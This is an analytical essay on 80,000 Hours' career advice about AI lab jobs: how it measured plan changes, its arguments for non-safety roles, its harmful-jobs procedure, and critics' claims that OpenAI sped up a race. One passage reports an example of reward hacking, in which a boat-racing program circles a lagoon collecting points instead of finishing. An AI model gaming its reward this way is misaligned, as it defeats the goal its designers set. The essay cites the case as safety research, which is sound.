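These figures are a poor guide to how many people went to AI labs. They include people who moved into biosecurity or took jobs at effective altruist charities, and even within AI safety, someone could earn a high rating by starting a PhD. The ratings also depended on guesses about the distant future. In 2017 the group valued its best plan change at the equivalent of $20 million in donations, with a plausible range from $700,000 to $60 million. That one person's change accounted for over a third of the value it claimed for all its plan changes up to then.

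Both OpenAI cases that 80,000 Hours described in its review of 2018 involved policy. Cullen, a Harvard law student, had planned to earn to give in corporate law or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to people in the field, which led to an internship and then a job at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Cullen intended to go on to OpenAI as a policy researcher. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this was unlikely to have happened without the group. Michael Page, a former lawyer, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then moved to a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought forward his move into direct work by two years.

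People with technical skills also moved between labs. Olsson went from OpenAI to Google Brain, and she mentioned on the podcast that Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, was about to move from Google Brain to OpenAI. A count that assigns each person to one lab can therefore be out of date within a year or two.

At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours knew of no clear example of someone changing jobs because of its job board. A year later the board was sending about 5,000 clicks a month to vacancies, and the group had tracked several placements, including at least one at DeepMind. It did not say in the review whether the DeepMind job was in safety.

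### How far people's own reports can be trusted

Some of the reports came from appeals to readers and listeners. Wiblin opened the episode with Olsson and Ziegler by asking anyone whose career plans the group had changed to fill in a survey. He said that donors needed such stories to keep funding the group, and that without them "80,000 Hours wouldn't exist". Grateful people are more likely to respond than people who spent months studying without success. The group could learn of new successes from the survey, but not how many of its readers had failed.

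People may also sincerely credit a call with an adviser for changing their career when friends in effective altruism would have given them the same idea a year later. 80,000 Hours tried to allow for this by reducing the credit it took, sometimes by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less.

80,000 Hours' 2018 review turned out to give the group too much credit for changing people's careers. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, the group's biggest funder, asked some of the people behind the review's best plan changes in more detail what they would have done otherwise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them described a much smaller role for the group than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the group's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours re-examined its records, it found that five of the 21 changes it had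 rated 100 or higher no longer met its standard. It called this the most important mistake it found in 2019, and stopped relying on people's own claims that it had redirected their careers.

A move that advances someone's career can also do harm. Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed with one person about the risks of some biology research. That person published the research to advance their career and later regretted it because it might have helped lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. By the end of 2018, the group had recorded only five plan changes as negative, but it conceded that it might be missing others.

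### After the guide

Anyone who first found 80,000 Hours through the guide would not have shown up in its figures for some time. The group found that people took about two years on average to go from first using its website to reporting a change rated 10. Its data for this period may also be worse than usual, because it removed the newsletter sign-up from its home page between April and November 2019. Sign-ups fell by about 40%, and newsletter subscribers were much more likely than others to answer its surveys.

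In November 2020, 80,000 Hours reported a net 11 new "top" plan changes and 188 others, under two new and stricter systems. It thought it had produced fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, although its budget had grown, and suspected that rapid audience growth had brought a one-off gain in 2017. There is no sign of a surge after the guide came out. But the totals cover every cause, and a few dozen additional safety engineers could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary year-to-year variation.

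80,000 Hours also tried to place people directly. In 2017 one adviser spent three weeks matching candidates to particular top jobs, which led to two hires and seven trials. The group then set up a headhunting programme, and in the 2018 review it hoped the programme could eventually become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. It paused the programme in January 2021 because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than one-to-one advice.

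The figures 80,000 Hours highlighted for 2021 and 2022 measured use of its services. It reported that it held three times as many advice calls in 2022 as in 2020, and that clicks on job board vacancies had also tripled (80,000 Hours, 2023). This is good evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how many people got jobs. For comparison, in September 2017, 225 people applied for advice and the group spoke to 41. It expected about eight of them to make a change rated 10 within 18 months, in any cause.

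When readers asked online how many careers had changed, Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, said he had never found a single measure strong enough to rely on. The best one took hundreds of hours to compile and lagged by years. Ratings of the same case often differed between two people, and even when one person rated it twice. Most of the evidence came from interviews by the group's own staff, which may have tempted people to say what the interviewers wanted to hear, and the group could not publish the case studies. It had last analysed its top plan changes in 2020.

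The figure closest to an answer is therefore still Todd's "several" people at leading centres, out of more than 100 advised. The OpenAI safety team that Ziegler joined had about six members, so even two or three more engineers would have made a large difference there.

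## Why did it count jobs outside safety teams as useful?

In July 2017, about 55 people worked at OpenAI, and only three or four of them did technical work on safety. Dario Amodei, one of those three or four, gave these figures in an interview with Wiblin at the lab (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017).

80,000 Hours and its podcast guests offered four reasons why someone worried about AI might take a lab job outside a safety team. The job builds skills they can later use for safety. It gives them some influence over the lab. Much of the work helps safety anyway. And if they declined, the lab would hire someone else, so one more employee hardly speeds up AI. These reasons appeared separately over about five years, in a problem profile, interviews and career reviews.

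### Skills for later

In his 2017 profile, Wiblin suggested that people heading for AI policy could build career capital at a company such as Google as a fallback. He thought anyone already qualified for long-term strategy research should do that instead, and others should work on short-term AI policy, for instance in a think tank or the military. If neither was possible, they should take whichever job would most improve their skills, network and credibility, and wait for a chance to work on the problem more directly. He warned that AI risk was a small part of what most of these employers did, so people might gain expertise or connections that were no use to them later.

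The case was stronger for technical staff. Amodei told Wiblin that safety work used "many of the same skills as any other area in machine learning". He was answering the worry that safety researchers would struggle to find commercial jobs afterwards, and he mentioned a colleague who had just left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. But if skills carry over from safety to commercial work, most of them should carry over in the other direction too. Amodei also said that OpenAI did not lower its machine learning standards for applicants who cared about safety. He thought that many people cared but that the field lacked very strong machine learning talent. Someone could develop that talent in capabilities work.

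Amodei had done something similar himself. Before OpenAI he worked on speech recognition, and found that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech understood Americans perfectly but did terribly with British or Indian accents, and gave no warning that it was failing. Researchers call it distributional shift when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. This became one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei wrote with researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere.

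Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, the two engineers Wiblin and Harris interviewed in 2018, also saw value in learning outside AI safety first. Ziegler said it was hard to learn how to do research and how to work on safety at the same time, because the safety field did not yet have well-developed methods. His colleague Paul Christiano had finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science before turning to safety. Olsson thought working only on safety problems was harmful, because people missed ideas and techniques from more established fields.

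Olsson cited a blog post by Andrew Critch to warn that people who feel they must be useful immediately may convince themselves that whatever they are doing is highly relevant to safety. She preferred them to accept that they were still learning. She said her own technical work had not yet had much impact, though it had put her in a position to do more.

None of this explains why someone should learn at a lab instead of, say, a bank. Chris Olah came closer in an August 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). By then he had spent four years at Google Brain, led OpenAI's team on interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and left to help start a new lab. He divided research ability into taste (picking good problems) and technique (carrying out the work). He said the best way to learn technique was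 to program alongside someone who already had it, because much of it is hard to pass on any other way.

A capabilities team at a top lab is a good place to learn technique because many people there can teach it, but it may be a worse place to learn taste in choosing problems. Olah suggested listing problems that seemed important and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. A mentor who cares mainly about performance will give high ratings to problems whose solutions would improve performance.

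Soon after publishing her guide for engineers, Olsson went further and wrote online that anyone who could get a job anywhere in Google Brain or DeepMind, or probably any industrial research lab, could "hill-climb" from there to a suitable mentor and relevant work. She based this on several fairly junior researchers she had come across who cared about the long-term risks and worked on relevant subjects, such as interpretability, without belonging to a safety team.

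Her evidence was weaker than her conclusion. The people she described showed that safety-relevant work could be done outside a safety team, but they were already doing it, so their example did not show that someone hired to make a product faster would move into it. The metaphor also has a drawback. In programming, hill-climbing is a search method that always moves to a better position nearby, and it often gets stuck on a small hill because every step towards a higher one leads downwards at first. An engineer whose next promotion always lies within the same product team could get stuck similarly.

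By 2022 some engineers had less need to learn elsewhere first. *Software engineering* (Hilton, 2022), a career review for 80,000 Hours, said that moving into safety engineering without machine learning experience was easier than 80,000 Hours had previously thought. Readers who could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a bug in one, within a few weeks could probably apply directly to top safety employers. Andy Jones had proposed almost the same test in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). For someone who passed it, a few years of capabilities work would mostly delay the safety work. The career capital argument applied best to people who could get a job at a lab but not yet on a safety team. Olsson's guide had suggested that this group might be small, because research engineering jobs outside safety were often more competitive.

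80,000 Hours still acted on the argument. The person leading its job board explained online that it listed some capabilities jobs mainly to help people build career capital, in the hope that they would later contribute more directly.

### Influence inside the lab

In 2017, Wiblin suggested that people could rise through an organisation such as Google and promote concern for safety there, but he warned that clumsy advocacy could make the whole subject look less credible. Todd went further in his later career review of safety research, writing that engineers who cared about safety would choose their priorities better and shift the culture around them. He added that people who understood the risks could promote concern for safety on research teams with another focus, "especially if you end up in a management position".

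On the 2018 podcast, Wiblin asked his guests whether it was worth having someone on a capabilities team who cared about safety but had little say over what the company released. Ziegler thought it was, because the more people who thought about these issues, the better. He said that OpenAI's safety team was well respected across the company, and that sympathetic colleagues on other teams could help a safety team earn that respect where it was lacking. But he thought working on safety directly was "significantly more valuable".

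Olsson was tougher, telling Wiblin and Harris that working somewhere and caring about safety in the abstract was "not an impact plan". She could imagine someone working their way up and changing how the organisation made decisions, but only if that person knew which ways of making decisions led to safer results. Knowing this is a separate skill that people do not necessarily learn from years of writing code.

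Olsson thought employees could have some influence before they were promoted. She said taking safety seriously could mean both choosing research that makes systems more reliable and being careful about what the company releases. Even an ordinary software engineer on Google's cloud service could contribute to the procedures for deciding what to build and release. Olsson herself spent about a fifth of her time on policy and outreach, including work with groups inside Google that were deciding how to put the company's security and privacy principles into practice.

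Amodei's account of OpenAI suggests that good safety research may persuade colleagues more effectively than safety-minded people on other teams do. He said most of the staff already thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. He and his colleagues tried to change this by publishing research, including *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The research persuaded some colleagues. Others replied that it was ordinary machine learning and asked what it had to do with much more powerful systems, a question that adding another safety-minded person to a capabilities team would not have answered.

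Personal relationships between labs did seem to matter. Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for years, and he thought friendships across the major organisations made conflict less likely and disagreements easier to settle. But he was talking about founders and the heads of research teams, and a new engineer has no such connections. New recruits can also gradually take on their colleagues' views instead of changing them.

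### Work that serves both

The third argument starts from the premise that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Hilton wrote that experimental results that help safety often overlap with results that could speed up the development of unsafe AI. In engineering, for example, making training cheaper helps a lab build more powerful models as much as it helps the lab study them. A single experiment on a very large neural network could cost millions of dollars, so even a small gain in efficiency was worth a lot. Hilton cited Olah's view that a systems researcher at Anthropic could easily make the lab at least 10% more efficient. On a $3 million experiment, that would save $300,000, about a year's pay for a senior engineer at a large American technology company.

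The research on human preferences is an even clearer case. People chose between pairs of short video clips. One program learned from these choices to predict what they wanted, and a second learned to behave accordingly. About half an hour of clicking was enough to teach a simple simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. Amodei told Wiblin that the method helped with safety by letting people state their goals more easily, and that it also solved tasks machine learning could not handle before.

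Sometimes capabilities work helped safety by accident. Amodei also worked on Universe, the computer-game project that Olsson had helped build, and saw it as a way to study safety by training a program on one racing game and then watching how it misbehaved in another. One of its games gave him an example of what safety researchers call reward hacking. A program was supposed to win a boat race but earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled a small lagoon full of targets, collecting points without ever finishing the race. Olsson's engineering had helped safety researchers demonstrate the problem, although OpenAI later scaled Universe back because the software did not work well with its training methods.

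These examples make it hard to condemn every job outside a safety team, but they do not show that a particular job is useful. Universe helped safety work because somebody on the safety team had a question they could use it to answer. An engineer who makes an advertising model cheaper to run might never meet anyone with such a question. The overlap between the two kinds of work also gives people on safety teams reason to worry about speeding up AI, since some of their results make it more capable.

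Hilton called it "a serious risk" that engineers would accidentally increase the danger from AI by speeding up the field, and said that 80,000 Hours did not know exactly which projects to avoid. He added that experts expected most non-safety projects not to cause harm. He thanked 13 people for help with the review but did not say which experts held this view or why. One of the 13 was Jones, whose post a few months earlier had urged readers to send great engineers to Anthropic. That does not make the view wrong, but readers who wanted to check it were given only an offer of advice from 80,000 Hours.

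### One more employee in a large field

Even if a job speeds up AI, one person may make very little difference. Amodei said in 2017 that his work perhaps accelerated progress slightly, "although that's probably a minor effect". When Wiblin asked whether it would be better for advanced AI to come sooner or later, Amodei replied that this was happening at the level of the whole field and he had little control over it. He preferred to focus on what he could change, such as the amount of safety research and how well the labs cooperated.

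Amodei was describing safety research, so we can't infer from his remarks how much a new capabilities researcher would speed up AI development. His own career is also a poor example of the argument, because four years later he had co-founded a third major lab. Few employees do anything like that, but a group that sought out exceptional people could not assume that all its recruits would have an average effect.

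The spending figures in the 2017 profile give the argument firmer support. Wiblin reported that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe, and that fewer than 100 people worked directly on safety. If staff numbers were roughly proportional to spending, more than 10,000 people worked on capabilities. One more person would then add about 1% to safety work but at most about 0.01% to capabilities work.

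But a tiny share of a very large harm can still matter. The same profile's case for safety research relied on this kind of reasoning, since each new researcher might reduce the risk of catastrophe by as little as one in a million. Suppose, for illustration, that adding another 10,000 people to capabilities work raised that risk by one percentage point. Each would have added one in a million, enough to cancel out the work of a safety researcher at the low end of the estimate, so a consistent argument has to count both effects.

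Olah compared research to a market in which people compete for promising ideas. Someone who works on a popular idea perhaps brings a result forward by a week or a month, while someone who works on an idea that others undervalue can achieve something that might not otherwise have happened for a long time. Olah tried to work on undervalued ideas, and he bet that people could understand neural networks with enough effort.

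Capabilities research is popular, so on this view one more researcher mainly brings results forward a little. But Olah thought that getting an important result a month sooner was valuable, which implies that getting a dangerous one a month sooner matters too. The harm depends on what safety researchers could have done with the extra month. Amodei said that more time was always good for safety, but he also thought the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before very powerful AI. In that case, slowing down earlier would help less. Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes essays the night before and so gains nothing from a later deadline.

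80,000 Hours had warned in 2015 that employers cannot always find an equally good replacement. Hilton's review gave a reason to think this applied to software, since many organisations he and his colleagues had spoken to were struggling to hire extremely talented engineers. The best engineers were therefore the hardest to replace, and 80,000 Hours most wanted to reach them.

### Weighing the four arguments

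A simple formula shows how the arguments fit together. Neither the formula nor the numbers below come from 80,000 Hours. Both are only illustrations. A job outside safety is worth taking if

sV + I > (1 − r)H

Here s is the chance that the person later moves to safety work, V is the extra value of that work, and I is the value of their influence in the meantime. H is the harm done by their whole contribution to capabilities, and r is the share of that contribution that a replacement would have made anyway, so only the remaining share, 1 − r, counts against them.

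Suppose V is 10, I is 0.5 and H is 20. The result then depends on s and r:

| Chance of moving to safety (s) | Share a replacement would do (r) | Benefit (sV + I) | Harm ((1 − r)H) | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 6 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

With r at 0.8, the person needs a better than 35% chance of moving to safety work. In the first case, lowering r from 0.8 to 0.7 reverses the answer. Nobody could measure r that precisely for a real vacancy, and 80,000 Hours had published no figure for s. People also tend to overestimate their chance of changing jobs later, when they will have a higher salary and friends on the team.

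V should include only what the lab job adds. If the person would have reached the same safety team just as soon from an ordinary software company, the move should not count toward V. The formula also leaves out any moral rule that forbids taking part in harmful work regardless of the calculated result.

The third and fourth arguments are in tension. Suppose the job also does some direct good, worth 5, because part of the work helps safety. If a replacement would have done 80% of the work, they would also have done 80% of that good, so the recruit adds only 1 to the benefit. A recruit cannot discount most of the harm because someone else would have caused it and still take full credit for the good. Influence is partly an exception, because if the replacement would not have cared about safety, whatever the recruit achieves by caring is additional.

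### Which advice depended on seniority

Influence depended most on seniority. Wiblin wrote of rising through the ranks, Todd of management, and Olsson of expertise combined with power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering*, the full version of Hilton's review, a new engineer at a large technology company usually spends about three years on small, closely supervised tasks and becomes a senior engineer after five to eight years. Some then go into management, while others become staff engineers, who set technical direction and contribute to the organisation's decisions without having to manage people.

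On that timetable, someone who started in 2018 would become a senior engineer between 2023 and 2026. Until then, their work would have added to capabilities, and most of their influence would still be ahead of them. Progress could be faster at a small lab. According to the review, people gain responsibility much sooner at fast-growing startups, and OpenAI in 2018 resembled one. Ziegler joined in May as the safety team's first engineer, and by the time of the interview a second had started and a third was about to. He felt that colleagues listened to his ideas about as much as they would have if he had been a research scientist, but he was on the safety team, where his colleagues already shared his concerns.

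The other arguments favoured junior staff, who had the most to learn. A lab could also replace them most easily, so their work did less additional harm. Both advantages shrank as they improved. An engineer good enough to lead a capabilities project may finally have some influence over the lab, but is also much harder to replace, and so bears more responsibility for what the project does. Hilton wrote that there were many more junior non-safety roles than roles focused on safety, so most readers who took his advice on such jobs would have started with a lot to learn and very little say in what the lab built.

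## When did it say a job was too harmful to take?

80,000 Hours held that most jobs whose work directly did serious harm were wrong to take, even if they did more good than harm overall. It set out the argument in June 2017 in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by MacAskill and Todd.

80,000 Hours revised the article in March 2023, four months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. 80,000 Hours had promoted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a good example of earning to give, and prosecutors had since charged him with fraud. The article's central position stayed the same. An older summary, reposted by the donor site Giving Compass, already called harmful careers a mistake "in the vast majority of cases". In the newer summary, 80,000 Hours also told readers to avoid doing anything in any job that seems very wrong by ordinary moral standards.

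Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact* shows that 80,000 Hours' main reasons against harmful careers were in place by mid-2018, since it was written while Scott Pruitt ran the US Environmental Protection Agency. The longest example in the 80,000 Hours article uses employment figures from March 2017, so the test it illustrates probably also dates from the first version. But 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that it had expanded its reasons, so some of the detail may have been added after 2017.

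### Why a surplus of good was not enough

Every career does some harm. A doctor will eventually make a mistake that kills a patient, and a vegan eats grain whose harvest kills field mice. 80,000 Hours therefore asked readers to consider how much harm a particular job did and how that harm came about, instead of condemning whole industries. For example, an overpaid banker wastes money, while a banker who commits fraud wrongs the people he deceives.

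80,000 Hours advised people to refuse a job by default if the harm was serious and direct. It compared taking such a job to killing one person and using the organs to save five. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, can object to the killing only if it makes things worse in the long run, perhaps because people become afraid of hospitals. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their outcome, object because it violates the victim's right to life. Most deontologists would still allow an exception if enough lives were at stake.

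80,000 Hours thought that even a consequentialist should usually turn down a harmful job. Such a job can damage the reputation of the person's movement, make the work look more acceptable to people who don't plan to do good with it, and gradually change the person's character. The benefits are also likely to be smaller than they seem, because someone who picks the option with the highest estimate among several has probably overestimated it. 80,000 Hours urged particular caution when people stood to gain money, status or influence, as many recruits to AI labs do.

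A consequentialist could also be wrong about ethics. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 26% towards deontology, while the rest favoured virtue ethics or something else. 80,000 Hours argued that people who are unsure about ethics should avoid acts that many reasonable people consider seriously wrong, especially as those people may later refuse to cooperate. A similar but less harmful job is often almost as good. Someone who wants to earn money to donate can go into venture capital instead of selling misleading financial products.

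80,000 Hours had already argued in 2015 that replaceability does not remove these objections, and that any harm a person adds still needs a justification. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health-law institute at Harvard, published a discussion of a corporate lawyer who gives to charity and whose work causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. It compared her to someone who bombs a target in war, knowing that civilians will die. Many people think it would be wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths this way to save 101 other civilians, so a small surplus of good would not excuse the lawyer either.

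MacAskill had given replaceability more weight in his earlier academic work. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, he had discussed the harm done by speculating on wheat but, because of his commitment to replaceability, had not counted that harm as a reason to choose another career.

### What could justify an exception

80,000 Hours gave readers a procedure for deciding whether a harmful job was permissible:

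1. Check that the total benefits exceed the harms, including the less visible ones. If they do not, refuse the job.
2. Ask whether the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, with high confidence. If so, they plausibly outweigh the moral objections.
3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, ask whether the job harms people as a means to an end, harms them without their consent, exploits them or is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

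The figure of 100 was the group's rough impression of what many philosophers think. The group suggested that people closer to consequentialism might accept 10, and firmer deontologists might want more than 1,000. These figures applied only if someone knew the size of the harms and benefits, so real decisions called for more caution. The group's extreme example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers.

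80,000 Hours considered someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimated that each dollar given to the charity did as much good as giving $80 to random Americans, so the donations were equivalent to giving them $4 million a year. It estimated that an average finance worker did about $70,000 of harm to the economy each year, so the benefits were more than 50 times the harms.

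A factor of 50 is less than 100, so the details of the job matter. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some lenders sold mortgages they knew the borrowers probably couldn't afford, and hid the risk. Donations would not excuse this, because the lenders deceived the people they harmed. 80,000 Hours saw no strong moral objection to working as a hedge fund trader who wins money from other professional investors. The trader also makes people worse off, but those investors understand the risk and choose to trade.

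80,000 Hours also considered people who join a harmful industry to improve it, as some recruits to AI labs hoped to do. Its example was spending a year on a factory farm publicising the conditions or developing better welfare standards. It thought this could be justified if the expected benefits were around 100 times the harms, and was more acceptable in a job that did not involve hurting the animals directly. It told readers to be cautious and to ask people outside the industry for advice.

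### Harm by accident

People can also make a problem worse while doing work that nobody would call harmful. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018) describes six ways this happens. People make mistakes through inexperience, damage their field's reputation, or take money and staff from better projects. They also commit a young field to a poor strategy, discourage others from working on a problem by announcing that they are handling it, and make it harder for everyone to coordinate.

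80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) acknowledged that the group's advice sent people to large, neglected problems, which were "precisely the problems where people can do the most damage". In a small field, one newcomer has a disproportionate effect on its reputation and early decisions. The current version of the full article it announced, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, suggests that AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area the group recommends.

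One danger is the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision. In Bostrom's example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

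Suppose ten people could each start the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently and act alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. If they act only when a majority agrees, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. Real colleagues gain less from consulting each other, because they have often read the same things and make the same mistakes.

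80,000 Hours told readers to discuss a project with other informed people in the field and try to reach agreement. If a significant minority still thought the project would do significant harm, readers should drop it. They didn't need to stop if others merely thought it useless. The advice had long covered the unilateralist's curse, but these instructions may date from after the FTX collapse, when the group added much more on avoiding accidental harm.

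The rule gives a worried minority something close to a veto, so it will sometimes block good projects. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. It also argued that real dangers, such as those of weapons technology, are already widely understood, so people who favour caution should point to a specific harm. That demand is reasonable when a project's dangers are well known, but it is harder to meet in a new field, where people may disagree about what the dangers are.

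Du Buisson (2022) made a different criticism in *How Should Career Choice Ethics Address Ignorance-Related Harms?*, which received an honourable mention in an Oxford essay prize. She argued that 80,000 Hours had overlooked the harm that privileged people do because they do not understand the lives their decisions affect. Careers that affect more people can do more of this harm. She thought someone offered the post of health minister should decline if an equally able candidate who better understood those lives would take it, which makes replaceability a reason to turn a job down.

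### Two jobs at an AI lab

Suppose a junior engineer joins a general product team at an AI lab and builds its billing pages. This work probably speeds up AI very little, and the lab could easily hire someone else to do it. The case mostly depends on the first step of the procedure. If the skills the engineer gains are likely to lead to useful work later, the benefits can exceed such a small harm. The remaining doubts are how the lab might change the engineer's views and whether another software company would teach the same skills.

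If the engineer applies the third step strictly, it may rule out the job, because nobody outside the lab has consented to even a tiny increase in risk from AI, and the benefits may not be 100 times the harm. But almost any job imposes some small risk on strangers, and 80,000 Hours did not mean to forbid them all. It also thought that harm caused as a side effect was probably permissible if the benefits were only two to five times as large. The sensible reading is that the engineer's harm is too small for the stricter questions to apply, but the procedure does not specify how small a harm must be to qualify.

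A senior researcher who finds ways to train large models with less computing power speeds up AI far more than someone who builds billing pages, and few people could do the research equally well. The researcher may believe that this work helps a careful lab stay ahead of reckless ones, in which case the benefit and the harm are both changes in the risk of catastrophe. If the researcher estimates that the lab's lead lowers the risk by two in a million and the faster progress raises it by one in a million, the estimated benefit is twice the harm. Overestimating the benefit or underestimating the harm by more than a factor of two would mean the job does net harm.

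To pass the second step, the researcher would need to be highly confident that the lab's lead lowers the risk 100 times as much as the speed-up raises it. It is hard to see what evidence could support that, so the case depends on the third step. The researcher does not want to endanger anyone, so the danger looks like a side effect. But the speed-up that raises the risk is also how the lab is supposed to stay ahead.

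Consent is even harder to assess. The public has not agreed to the added risk, which counts against taking the job. But if the researcher is right, the same people are safer overall, unlike the person in the organ example, who dies so that others can live. The procedure does not settle whether it wrongs people to expose them to a risk without asking, if doing so improves their own chances.

The advice against acting alone is clearer about publishing research than about taking the job, because a new employee joins an existing project instead of starting one. Once the researcher publishes a method for cheaper training, every lab can use it and nobody can take it back, so the researcher should keep it private if a significant minority of informed colleagues think publication would do serious harm.

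### Jobs that advance capabilities

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI labs, in which it said that speeding up AI capabilities in general was probably harmful, though many roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. It wrote that it was "really unclear" how jobs that advance capabilities fit its framework for harmful work. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could do harm by advancing capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

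Its main reason was that a leading and careful AI project might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It also said that many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. This is hard to reconcile with the organ example, in which a surgeon who refuses to kill one person fails to prevent five deaths. Most people do not consider that as bad as killing five people. Without a distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, the deontological part of the framework has little effect, and the decision again depends on whether the benefits exceed the harms.

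Even then, the argument works only for someone who can tell which lab is careful, and 80,000 Hours could not tell. It considered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "reasonably inclined towards safety", but was not confident enough to recommend any one of them. People it had spoken to held strong and conflicting opinions about which was best. Its procedure required high confidence before large benefits could override a moral objection. A researcher who does not know whether their employer is careful or reckless cannot have that confidence.

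Staff at every lab can argue that they are speeding up their employer to keep a careful project in front. If researchers at three rival labs all act on this argument, none of the labs may gain much of a lead, and all three may reach dangerous systems sooner. A commenter on the forum version similarly asked whether it was wise to send people to competing labs if the aim was for the whole field to move slowly.

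Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, wanted the companies to prove that a careful project could reduce the risk at all, because the technology looked fundamentally uncontrollable to him. Benjamin Hilton, replying to comments on the review, had said it would be weird not to consider working at what could be one of the world's most beneficial organisations, but that readers should also consider the chance that it was one of the most harmful. This uncertainty is a good reason to investigate a lab before applying, but a researcher who still cannot tell whether it is beneficial or harmful has no basis for claiming the exception.

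## What did critics object to, and how were they answered?

Some critics were much surer than 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was doing harm. At first they criticized the lab and the foundation that funded it. By 2022, others also blamed people for taking jobs at AI labs and blamed 80,000 Hours for sending them there. These criticisms need separate answers, because a harmful lab may still have some useful jobs, and a job that suits an experienced researcher may be a bad one to recommend to newcomers.

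### Did OpenAI start a race?

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander weighed the newly launched OpenAI's promise to share its research freely. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, he wrote, openness stops any single owner from gaining too much power. But he warned that the most careless person in the world will always be the first to make full use of a published design. This danger matters far more in a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes very quickly from below human ability to far above it.

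In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman went further and objected to OpenAI's existence. He argued that DeepMind had held a large enough lead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. Now that it had a credible rival, he wrote, each lab might skip safety steps if it saw the other hurrying. He added that OpenAI was publishing results that helped others catch up, including groups that might care less about safety.

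Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. If so, his objection was that OpenAI would draw money, attention and talented recruits away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the long-term problem. He added that he would not be surprised if he changed his mind as he learned more.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook already had serious AI research groups before OpenAI existed, so the field had never been a contest between two labs. Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that a race was starting but blamed the success of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won all 60 games against other professionals. Schreiber expected Asian governments to respond with supercomputers.

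Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and had once shared a house with Hoffman, conceded more. He agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) and that coordination is harder with more groups. But he thought a well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve cooperation as to damage it. He asked whether Hoffman, in Elon Musk's position and believing that Google and DeepMind would probably act destructively, would have left the field to them and hoped for the best. Christiano also expected openness to matter little, because future competitors would need hardware and researchers much more than the published results of 2017.

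Apart from the point about DeepMind's lead, these were mostly forecasts, and by 2022 there was some evidence on them. That August, an OpenAI employee published a post to correct misconceptions about the company. Sam Altman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft. The employee wrote that the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and of the service that gave customers access to it, had created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around such models. He did not think OpenAI had predicted this, but he thought it could have, with difficulty.

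A former employee replied that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI and had not adequately considered the downsides. Many of OpenAI's early staff, this person said, had argued that slower research would let computing hardware build up, so that AI would later advance more suddenly. The former employee thought this effect was real and mattered more than the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed, but thought that speed had larger downsides, such as leaving the safety community less time to grow.

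Hoffman seems to have been right that OpenAI would make the field more competitive, but he was probably wrong about how. Another participant in the 2022 discussion attributed almost all the acceleration to larger models and to products that attracted money and hype, which fits Christiano's view that published results mattered little.

### The $30 million grant

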